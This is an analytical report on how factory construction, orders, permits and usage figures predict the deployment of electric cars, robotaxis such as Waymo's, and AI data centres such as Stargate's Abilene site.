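China also built more battery capacity than it could use, even though it had the world's largest market for electric cars. The International Energy Agency estimates that Chinese battery plants used less than 40% of their cell-making capacity in 2023. The construction of these factories correctly predicted that electric cars would become common in China, but their capacity was more than twice their actual output.

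Government support explains part of the surplus. National purchase subsidies from 2013 and a 2018 rule requiring a share of carmakers' output to be electric created demand, while provinces offered grants, cheap loans and industrial parks. Because local governments shared the cost of failed plants with the owners, construction is weaker evidence of the owners' confidence.

A rule can also create orders for equipment that is then little used. In 2022, China required new wind and solar farms to install storage, and companies announced a record $86 billion of battery factories that year. Larsen and colleagues report that many of the storage systems were low-quality and little used, and the government dropped the requirement in February 2025.

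Building too many factories can speed deployment even as it ruins the companies that build them, because competition lowers prices and more people can afford the product. The price of Chinese solar panels, the clearest example, fell 60% between 2022 and 2024 as new factories opened. An idle battery plant is a failure for its investors, but it may be a reason to raise a forecast of electric car use.

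In mid-May 2026, the Chinese government paused new battery projects while it reviewed existing capacity, citing the surplus and underused plants. Projects with the necessary approvals were exempt, so factories will keep opening for some time. In the third quarter, Chinese spending on battery plants fell by a third from the previous quarter. If companies finish everything they have planned or started, Chinese cell capacity will still nearly double by 2030, but past plans of this kind have predicted factory construction much better than battery sales.

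### Three ways to build a robotaxi

Electric vehicles test whether a factory predicts demand. With robotaxis, it is also uncertain whether the product will work and whether regulators will allow it. Three companies took very different risks when they prepared to build driverless cars in large numbers.

| | Cruise Origin | Tesla Cybercab | Waymo's Mesa plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Purpose-built, with no steering wheel or pedals | Purpose-built, with no steering wheel or pedals | Cars from other makers, fitted with Waymo's driving system |
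| Site | GM's plant in Detroit | Tesla's plant in Texas | A plant in Arizona, run with the supplier Magna |
| Other use if robotaxis fail | Almost none for the vehicle | Almost none for the vehicle | Ordinary cars, if not yet converted |
| State in late 2026 | Abandoned | In production, but not in volume | Running far below capacity |

GM and its subsidiary Cruise unveiled the Origin, a driverless electric shuttle, in 2020. American safety standards are written for cars with drivers. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, but only for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. GM applied in 2022 and did not receive one. Even with an exemption and a huge factory, it could have put no more than 2,500 Origins a year on the road until the rules changed.

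GM paused production of the Origin in November 2023, a month after the San Francisco crash that led to Cruise losing its permits. In July 2024, it postponed the vehicle indefinitely, citing regulatory uncertainty about the design, and took a $583 million charge. Cruise planned to use a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric car, instead. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

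The $583 million was a large sum, but GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, mostly for software and staff. The Detroit plant stayed open because it also makes electric trucks. GM's spending on the Origin was evidence that it sincerely expected to run robotaxis. But GM knew much more about making vehicles than about whether officials would approve one without a steering wheel, and it lacked that approval.

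Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater, has a similar design. Elon Musk presented it in October 2024 and soon spoke of making at least 2 million a year. Tesla started production in Texas in 2026 but postponed volume production. The cars built so far show little beyond Tesla's ability to make the Cybercab. Tesla launched its robotaxi service with its Model Y, which it builds by the hundred thousand, so a shortage of vehicles did not keep the service small. Until Tesla's software can run many cars without staff on board, building Cybercabs faster would mainly add unused cars.

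Waymo committed the least money per vehicle. Its plant in Mesa adds sensors and computers to cars that Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai build, so Waymo does not need body presses or paint shops, and it can change suppliers. The plant can equip tens of thousands of cars a year, but Waymo's fleet grew by only about 1,800 cars a year between May 2025 and October 2026, less than a tenth of the plant's capacity even if that is only 20,000. The plant's output was somewhat higher than the fleet's growth because some new cars replaced old ones.

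Waymo, which has by far the most driverless cars in service, built the cheapest of these three factories. Even this modest plant was a credible sign that Waymo's fleet would grow, because the company already had a working service and had overcome the obstacle that stopped Cruise. The plant's capacity is a poor guide to how fast the fleet will grow. Waymo's plan to quintuple its fleet would need about 16,000 more cars, which the plant could build in less than a year at full capacity, so the pace will depend on the supply of cars, permits and riders.

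### Do spending plans predict spending?

Companies' spending plans can predict total business investment well. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) used a US government survey that asked companies how much they planned to spend on buildings and equipment. The plans explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the yearly growth of total business investment. Plans announced by hydrogen developers and robotaxi companies have been much less accurate.

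Surveyed investment totals are more reliable than factory announcements for several reasons. A survey of plans for the next year includes many projects whose contracts are already signed, while a press release may come five years ahead. Companies also have little to gain from exaggerating in a government survey. Errors partly cancel out across thousands of firms, since one company's abandoned plant offsets another's unplanned one. Lamont's result is therefore evidence that the total is reliable, but not that any single company's plan is.

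In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used Duke University's quarterly survey of chief financial officers and found that the officers' expectations of profit growth explained both planned and actual investment well. But the officers made predictable errors, because they tended to assume that recent profits would continue. If managers extrapolate like this, a whole industry can overbuild at the top of a boom. American and Chinese battery makers announced their largest investments in 2022, when electric car sales were growing fast.

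Both studies compare plans with money spent, and neither measures whether anyone used what the money bought. A forecaster can reasonably expect most factory spending planned for next year to happen, but the vehicle industry has a much worse record of keeping finished factories busy.

### When a factory is only a ceiling

A factory limits deployment when the product cannot come from anywhere else. Americans can import electric cars, so American capacity has never limited the number on the road. Only one company makes the Cybercab, so the number in service cannot exceed the number it has built. This limit lasts until another plant opens. Of the 380 clean technology factories that companies had announced in the United States since August 2022, 161 were operating by the end of March 2025. Announcements peaked in late 2022, so many owners evidently needed more than two years to open a plant, and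 a forecaster can treat capacity over the next year or two as nearly fixed.

A factory also makes deployment likely when the main obstacle is a shortage of manufacturing capacity. This was the case for pneumococcal vaccines, and for Chinese electric cars once subsidies and falling prices had created buyers. Capacity was not the main obstacle for the Lightning at $55,000 or for the Origin without an exemption. If customers are waiting and regulators have already approved the product, construction is probably the best advance evidence of deployment. Otherwise, it indicates only how many vehicles could be built.

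Sales of a similar product at a similar price are the most useful check, but how the owner pays for the plant also matters. Demand that depends on a subsidy can disappear within a quarter, as it did among American car buyers in late 2025, while a factory takes years to plan and build. A plant whose orders depend on a subsidy should therefore get a lower estimate than one that could sell its output without it.

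Stopping production can be a stronger signal than starting it. Ford cut the Lightning plant to one shift in April 2024, 20 months before it ended the truck, and GM paused the Origin 13 months before it left the robotaxi business. A halt, like a withdrawn target, is hard to mistake for publicity. Some halts have temporary causes, such as the aluminium fire, so a forecaster should first check whether the company has stopped only the new product or everything made from the same materials.

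## Paid use, fleet size and growth rates

Ford's sales of electric pickups were a better guide to the truck's future than its reservation list or its factory. Sales are an operating figure, a measure of what people already do with a technology. Other operating figures include paid rides, vehicles in service, miles driven and a product's share of new purchases. Reporting these figures doesn't commit anyone to anything, but forecasters can use them as an alternative to commitments.

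A paid robotaxi ride takes place only if the car works, the regulator allows it and a customer accepts the price, so a count of paid rides reflects all three conditions at once, at least at the present scale. The count does not show that the business is profitable. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, does not publish Waymo's results separately, but *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the growth in rides may reflect investors' willingness to accept losses.

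Operating figures give little advance warning because they describe past use and are published late. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported the state regulator's figures for July to September on 25 November, when the July rides were already about four months old. Such figures are useful for forecasting only while growth continues much as before.

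### Waymo's rides

Waymo provided 4 million passenger trips in 2024 and 15 million in 2025, up from fewer than a million in 2023, according to Contrary Research.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Months to double, at the pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 |
| December 2024 | 150,000 | 7 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 |
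| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 |
| September 2026 | About 600,000 (estimate) | About 20 |

The figures for 2024 come from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026), *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone* (Mathews, 2024) and Waymo (2024). The next two come from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. All are minimums that Waymo chose to announce, usually when it passed a round number. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo put its weekly rides at more than 450,000, but in its funding announcement the next month it said only "more than 400,000". In mid-November, *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) still reported "more than half a million", the milestone Waymo had announced eight months earlier. Waymo would probably have announced it if weekly rides had passed 750,000.

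The September estimate starts from California, where the regulator publishes ride counts every quarter, whether or not they are favorable to the company. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg fleet estimates that total a little over 2,100 cars for San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car made about 24 trips a day. If the 1,500 or so cars in other states were equally busy, Waymo's total was about 600,000 rides a week.

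Herger's estimate of about 0.9 million rides a week, close to Waymo's goal of a million by the end of 2026, was therefore too high. It would have required about 36 trips per car per day. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in February, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware*, and with less than four weeks of the year left, it will almost certainly miss the goal.

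California's figures also show a mid-year dip. Rides peaked at about 330,000 a week in April, fell to 315,000 in June, by Road to Autonomy's count, and averaged about 288,000 in July and August. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and began returning to them at the end of July. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with this pause. Ridership in September was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak.

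On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways again because the cars had kept entering construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Neither change was foreseeable from September's record count.

### The fleet and the plan to quintuple it

Waymo had about 700 cars in mid-2024, more than 1,500 in May 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026. Sources disagree on the fleet's size between the last two dates. Oh gives more than 3,000 for December 2025, while New Mobility News gives about 2,500 for February 2026. One figure may include every car Waymo owns and the other only those in service.

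Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, people familiar with the company's plans told Semafor (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The first target means adding as many cars in ten weeks as Waymo had accumulated in its whole history, so it makes more sense as a count of cars owned. Waymo expects to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Adding the 3,500 to 4,000 Jaguars it has probably received gives about 9,000, before subtracting retired cars.

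From May 2025 to October 2026, Waymo's fleet doubled about once a year. At that rate it would reach about 9,000 cars by the end of 2027. If Waymo instead kept adding the same number of cars each month, it would reach about 6,000. To meet the second target of 20,000, the fleet would have to double every six months.

Waymo can probably afford its planned expansion. Herger cites an estimate of $98,000 to $115,000 for each finished Zeekr robotaxi, so 16,000 more would cost under $2 billion, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October. But the United States taxes Chinese cars at 127.5% and bans those that contain software for connected or autonomous driving, so Waymo's supply depends on Hyundai and on the government not tightening the rules. A forecast of around 10,000 cars seems reasonable. That is above the trend because the cars are already arriving and Waymo has the loan, but it is only half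 the plan because Waymo has never grown its fleet so fast and does not yet have enough riders for that many cars.

### Cars without riders

A fleet count does not measure utilisation, because it counts busy and idle cars equally. For a robotaxi, utilisation can mean rides per car or the share of miles driven with a passenger.

In California, the share of Waymo's miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in August 2023 to 56% in December 2025, according to Latent Space's *Waymo Robotaxi Data Shows Passenger Mileage Share Climbs from 36% to 56%* (2026). The trend reversed in the third quarter of 2026, when 47.9% of miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. By a rough calculation, 85% of the extra miles were driven without a passenger.

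Hubbard offers three possible reasons: the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing new territory, or the partial return to freeways left them badly distributed. The last two would be temporary, but the first would not, and it matters most for the fleet plan. If Waymo ran 8,000 cars and demand stayed at 600,000 rides a week, each car would average about 11 trips a day, less than half the daily average for California's cars in September.

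Empty miles also cost money. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the need for help grew with miles driven rather than rides sold. A forecaster who saw only the fleet size or the mileage would have thought Waymo had a good summer.

The same filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. The list shows where Waymo may offer rides, not where it gave any, so the count is closer to a commitment than to an operating figure.

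### Electric cars' share of sales

Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, have a much longer data series. Their share of new cars worldwide rose from 4% in 2020 to 25% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's (2026) summary of International Energy Agency (IEA) data. It was 24% in the first half of 2026, and the IEA expects 29% for the whole year (*Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty*, 2026).

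In China the share rose from about 6% in 2020 to almost 55% in 2025, and the agency expects more than 60% in 2026. In the United States it reached about 10% in 2024, up from about 2%, and then stopped rising. It fell to 6% or 7% in the last quarter of 2025, after the buyers' tax credit ended. A world average would have been a poor forecast for either country, even though the same technology was on sale in both.

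Sales can also fall after take-off. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the electric share of car sales in Canada dropped from nearly 17% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, partly because a rebate ended. New Zealand's electric car sales fell by 70% in 2024 after the government withdrew a discount. Germany's electric share reached 31% in 2022 and only returned to about that level in 2025.

Electric cars' share of sales overstates how widely they are used, because cars last for many years. About 5% of the cars on the world's roads were electric at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% of new cars.

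### Fitting a curve to early growth

The usual way to extrapolate is to fit a logistic curve, which follows a technology's growth from its first users to saturation:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + a × e^(−rt))

N is the number in use at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and a sets how far below the ceiling the curve begins. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K), so it falls to half its initial value when the technology reaches half its ceiling, which is also when yearly additions peak.

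Early data barely constrain K. Here are two curves for an invented fleet, in thousands of vehicles. Curve A has K = 50, a = 99 and r = 0.80. Curve B has K = 250, a = 489 and r = 0.77.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 5.01 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 28 | 43 |
| 8 | 43 | 123 |
| 10 | 48 | 205 |
| Ceiling | 50 | 250 |

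The curves differ by at most 2% over the first four counts, which is less than the uncertainty in Waymo's own fleet figures, but seven years later one is more than four times the other. A forecaster could look for slowing growth, since A's growth rate has dropped from 0.79 to 0.72 by year 3 and B's only from 0.77 to 0.75, but one bad summer would hide the difference. The ceiling becomes clear only after growth has slowed a good deal, which is too late to help with most of the forecast.

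Even a clear slowdown in world sales growth can give a misleading estimate of final adoption, because the world total adds up many national curves at different stages and need not have the shape of any of them. World sales of electric cars rose by about 3.5 million in each of the five years to 2025, so the percentage growth rate fell. A logistic curve grows by nearly equal amounts only around its midpoint, so a forecaster who fitted one would take 2023, the middle of those five years, as the halfway point. Electric cars had about 18% of sales that year, which implies a ceiling of about 36%. China is already far above that, and Norway reached 97% in 2025.

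Waymo's figures have a similar problem. A curve fitted to its California rides since the spring would put the ceiling not far above the current number, but in August the state allowed Waymo to expand into 13 more counties, and each new area raises the ceiling.

### How past extrapolations turned out

Official projections of solar power were far too low. The International Energy Agency's 2010 outlook implied about 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world reached that level in early 2015, and by 2024 it had more than ten times as much. The agency's 2020 outlook for electric vehicles was also too low, but by less. It put 2025 sales at almost 14 million, or 10% of all road vehicles sold, but actual sales of electric cars exceeded 20 million, a quarter of the car market. However, the agency based that scenario on policies governments had already announced and did not offer it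 as a prediction.

People who extend a recent growth rate tend to overestimate deployment. Waymo's California trips roughly tripled in the year to September 2025, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. Another tripling would have meant about 3 million trips in September 2026, twice the actual number. Electric car sales in China grew by more than 75% a year from 2020 to 2024. Another year at that rate would have brought sales to about 19 million in 2025, but actual sales were a little over 13 million.

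The choice of growth curve can matter more than the data. World sales of electric cars were about 3 million in 2020 and 6.5 million in 2021, figures that fit both linear and exponential growth. A forecaster who added 3.5 million a year from then on would have predicted 20.5 million for 2025, almost exactly right. One who assumed the same percentage growth each year would have predicted over 140 million, more than the total number of cars sold worldwide that year.

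The IEA's short-range forecasts have done well. The agency reports that the 2025 share matched its forecast, and it has raised its 2026 forecast only from 28% to 29% since May. Such forecasts are easy because the agency already has several months of the year's sales data when it makes them.

The agency's scenarios for 2035 put electric cars at 46% or 53% of car sales, depending on which policies it counts. If electric car sales kept rising by 3.5 million a year, they would equal about two-thirds of today's car market by then, so the agency is again assuming a slowdown, and this time it may be right. It expects sales to grow by about 10% in 2026, or only about 2 million cars, and to stagnate in China.

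### Should forecasters ignore commitments?

The record of announcements and orders gives forecasters some reason to ignore commitments and follow use alone. That would have worked for electric cars after 2020, when sales would have been a better guide than the targets that carmakers later withdrew.

Counts of paid use can't help predict deployment before paid use begins. In December 2018, Waymo, Uber, Ford and Lyft all had zero paid driverless rides. Only their commitments and pilots distinguished them, and the best evidence was that Waymo had run cars with nobody at the wheel. Small amounts of paid use are also unreliable evidence. Cruise was selling driverless rides in August 2023 but had stopped by the end of October.

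Robotaxis may well be past take-off as a share of taxi trips, at least in San Francisco, although Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* still describes them as only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. They are far from take-off as a share of all car journeys, because Americans make several hundred million car journeys a day and Waymo provides fewer than 90,000. Relying on use alone is therefore much harder to justify when forecasting how Americans will travel in 2035 than when forecasting Waymo's rides next spring.

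Even a forecast for next spring needs more than usage data. A forecaster can't tell from ride counts that a regulator is about to close the freeways, that a subsidy will expire or that 5,100 cars are on their way from China, but can learn these things from commitments and permits. After take-off, the main value of commitments and permits is to warn that the growth rate is about to change.

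## Commitments to build AI capacity

Unlike a robotaxi company, which needs a permit and a car before it can sell a ride, an AI company can offer a new model to millions of people the day it finishes testing, but only if it has enough computing capacity to serve them. That capacity takes a year or more to build and costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so companies announce, contract for and finance it well before anyone uses it.

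### What has to be built

An AI data centre needs a building with cooling equipment, thousands of specialised chips, and a large supply of electricity. Engineers measure its size in IT power, the electricity that its computing equipment draws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, estimates in its *Methodology* that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. Cooling and other overheads raise a site's peak demand roughly 20% to 40% above its IT power, and developers often quote this larger total.

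A company that puts up the building has committed less than a third of the full cost. It can still delay buying the chips or rent the space to someone else, so a finished building alone is a weaker commitment than the project's announced cost suggests.

When customers have already rented nearly every chip, AI use can grow only if companies install more chips or make their models use less computing power. But more capacity does not guarantee more use, because, as Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes, companies run experiments, train models and serve users on the same sites. For example, a company that uses 60% of its computing power for research and training and 40% for serving customers could serve 50% more customers by reversing the two shares, without building anything. It could also double its capacity, use all of the increase for training and serve no more customers than before.

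### Headline programmes and letters of intent

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. While the first site was under construction, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the joint venture had apparently signed no contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* reported that by September 2025 the partners had named sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion.

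Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity in April 2026, when six had none running. By November, the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 1.2 GW, or about 13% of the plan. It had cost about $31 billion, or 6% of the $500 billion planned over four years, and nearly half of that time had passed. The 6% excludes money already spent on the unfinished sites.

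OpenAI also plans a single campus larger than the seven sites combined, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), which reported the lease in August.

Other developers announce at a similar pace. *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* (Robb, 2026) reports that they announced more than 70 AI sites of over 1 GW in about a year. In late 2026, only two sites known to Epoch AI had passed 1 GW of IT power. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites the research firm GlobalData, which found that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction. Most were too recent for that to mean much. But 149 projects from 2023 had not started either, and few data centres take that long to begin once money and power are in place.

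A letter of intent is only slightly stronger evidence than an announcement. In September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia signed one with OpenAI, under which it would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders that there was no assurance of a final agreement. In February 2026, it put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead. Like Waymo's minivan order, the letter was good evidence that the two companies would do business, but not of how much.

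### Contracts, spending and chip orders

Cloud companies report the value of signed contracts for services they have not yet delivered, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. These contracts are usually binding. Google Cloud's backlog reached $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and demand exceeded capacity, according to *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026). Oracle's stood at $664 billion at the end of August, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

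Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months, according to Wallstreetcn's report of its earnings call. That is roughly $110 billion a year, more than the $90 billion or so that Oracle expects from its whole business this financial year. To meet that forecast, Oracle must build quickly, and its customers must be able to pay much larger bills than they do now. OpenAI alone reportedly agreed in 2025 to spend about $300 billion. If a customer became insolvent, Oracle might not collect the revenue it had contracted for. The rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating partly because the company relies on a few large customers.

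Capital spending is stronger evidence because the company has already spent the money. The table uses combined figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| | 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|
| Forecast in January | At least $640 billion |
| Forecast in July | $720–745 billion |
| Forecast in October | $720–740 billion |
| Spent by the end of September | More than $515 billion |

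To meet the October forecast, the four companies need to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, after spending just over $210 billion in the third. The January forecast was at least 12% too low, though it includes Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft. Hydrogen developers' and carmakers' forecasts were nearly always too high. The four companies' record fits Lamont's finding that companies' plans for the coming year predict total investment well.

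Spending is still not the same as working capacity. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The spending may also become harder to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by five large firms, including Oracle, is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or issue new shares.

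Chip makers also report orders. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put orders for its two latest generations of chips at $500 billion through the end of 2026, including chips already shipped. In March 2026, he raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Nvidia doesn't publish the terms, so outsiders can't tell what a buyer would lose by cancelling. Much of this money also appears in the cloud companies' forecasts. For example, Microsoft's budget for a server and Nvidia's order for its chips reflect the same commitment.

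### Power contracts and phantom requests

Technology companies have signed long contracts for electricity, and the nuclear ones have drawn the most attention. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner planned to restart. The same year, Google agreed to buy up to 500 megawatts (MW) by 2035 from reactors that Kairos Power would develop, and Amazon backed a plan by X-energy for more than 5 GW by 2039. The Three Mile Island reactor had run for decades, but neither Kairos nor X-energy had built a commercial reactor, and American owners have often abandoned projects to build even conventional ones. Even if the new reactors all arrive on time, they will hardly affect how much AI people can use before 2030.

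On-site gas plants matter more over the next few years. In November 2026, Texas issued a permit for 620 gas engines, totaling 2.6 GW, to power OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County (Thomas 2026, Cleanview newsletter). Construction was already well under way, although an earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs. Building before the power was permitted shows confidence but also leaves the builders exposed to permitting delays. Texas had just resumed approvals after a two-month pause, and its governor-elect has promised another pause. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had disclosed no power source.

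Requests to utilities are the least reliable power figures, because one data centre can appear several times. A developer that wants a single 500 MW site may ask four utilities for 500 MW each and build wherever it gets power first. Together the utilities then report 2,000 MW of demand, but the developer will use at most 500 MW. If three developers are competing to host the same tenant, each may file its own set of requests. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the results phantom data centres.

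In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centres made up over 87% of the total. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros classed 311 GW as phantom demand in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (SemiAnalysis, 2026). The remaining 99 GW would still more than double the state's peak.

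Texas then required applicants to prove that they controlled the land, to accept cuts in supply during shortages and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings slowed. The fee alone probably did little to slow them. If, for illustration, a place in the queue is worth a modest $10 million to a developer that ends up building, paying $100,000 makes sense whenever the chance of building is above 1%. Requiring proof of land is a better filter, because a developer who files in four places has to secure four sites.

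### Abilene, from bare land to operation

Abilene is the best-documented large site. Crusoe, an American data-centre developer, built it. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The table combines the companies' promises with estimates of running capacity from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Event | IT power running |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Crews begin clearing land | 0 |
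| October 2024 | Crusoe's lawyers expect two buildings to go live in 2025 | 0 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate | 0 |
| March 2025 | Crusoe promises power to two buildings by mid-2025 and all eight complete by mid-2026 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Building 1 in operation | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | Building 2 in operation | 206 MW |
| March 2026 | Date for the whole site is now the end of 2026 | 206 MW |
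| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | Oracle has handed over six buildings | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation (estimate) | 824 MW |

Abilene has reached its promised size, since its 824 MW of IT power corresponds to the 1.2 GW that the companies quote for the whole site. The full site was four or five months late, with half of its capacity running by mid-2026. The earliest promise, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) published for Crusoe, was met about a week early.

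Crusoe (2025) promised that the first two buildings would have power by mid-2025. This promise is harder to score because a building can have electricity for months before its chips are ready. Crusoe (2026) maintains that the company energised both buildings in under a year, but the first did not work fully until September and the second until December.

The Stargate announcement gave forecasters little new information about Abilene, because builders had been clearing the land for eight months. It was more informative about the expansion from two buildings to eight, although Crusoe's lawyers had already described a 1.2 GW plan.

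Some commitments also passed from one company to another. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads* gives mid-2027 as the date for its first building. Counting OpenAI's withdrawal as a cancelled data centre would have subtracted capacity that another customer wanted. A site with power and a builder is better evidence that someone will run AI there than that a particular company will.

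Epoch AI's estimates come mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Analysts count the cooling units on and around a building, estimate each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and work out how much computing equipment the units could cool:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Timing is also uncertain because a finished roof doesn't show whether the chips inside are working. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted four Abilene buildings as operational. A few days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running, which matches two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the other two to late May. It also inferred the date for the last two buildings from the pace of earlier ones, since Oracle had not given one.

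### How much capacity arrives late

Researchers have published several estimates for 2025 and 2026, and most of them fall between a third and a half.

| Estimate by | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | Database of announced projects | Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% late and another 10% with quietly changed dates |
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | Same database, with signs of construction | 30–50% of projects due in 2026 expected to be late |
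| SynMax, 2026 | Satellite images | About 40% of sites due in 2026 likely to be more than three months late |
| University of Oxford and Marex, April 2026 | Study of planned AI data centres | 35–50% behind schedule |

Only the 2025 figures in the table, from Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026), describe a finished year. If the two groups don't overlap, about 64% of the projects kept their dates, a far better record than that of hydrogen plants. But the hydrogen record measures capacity, while the data-centre figure counts projects, so the comparison would favour data centres less if a few very large sites were late.

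Most of the missed dates were delays rather than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports nine cancellations in Sightline's data, and up to 11 GW due in 2026 that showed no sign of construction in February, when a typical build took 12 to 18 months. Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) puts the total due that year at 16 GW, so up to about 69% of it had not visibly been started. A forecast that 30–50% would be late therefore assumes that some of those sites were further along than they looked, or would be built unusually fast. Patrizio's figures come from a July report by the firm Currence, but they match Sightline's so closely that the two should count as one piece of evidence.

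The satellite study is more independent. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the companies involved denied the delays. In Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), Stephen Lezak, one of the Oxford researchers, calls the inflated or postponed part of the total "bragawatts".

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim that half of the 2026 capacity is in trouble. They found that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than the 5 GW that Sightline counted as under construction in the United States. Over six months, their forecast of the capacity that large technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast of rented capacity by less than 5%. They schedule speculative projects for 2028 or later, so delays to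 those projects don't lower the 2026 forecast.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right, because Sightline measures how often announced dates hold, while SemiAnalysis measures how well a specialist can predict openings after discarding the weak announcements. SemiAnalysis's method is the better guide to total capacity next year, but its model is private. Sightline's rate is the one to use when judging a press release.

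The real delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe resemble the broken promises about robotaxis. DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the United States, planned to deliver 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Companies with money and experience can also face delays. Oracle told investors that its New Mexico campus would start serving its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 because the site depends on a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved.

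Oracle disputes the importance of such delays. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts in September that construction in New Mexico was going well and that the site did not affect the year's forecasts. He added that a plan relying on every delivery arriving is a "bad plan" (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*). Oracle handed over 850 MW in about a quarter, none of it from New Mexico or Wisconsin, so a forecast of its total capacity can still be accurate if one site is late.

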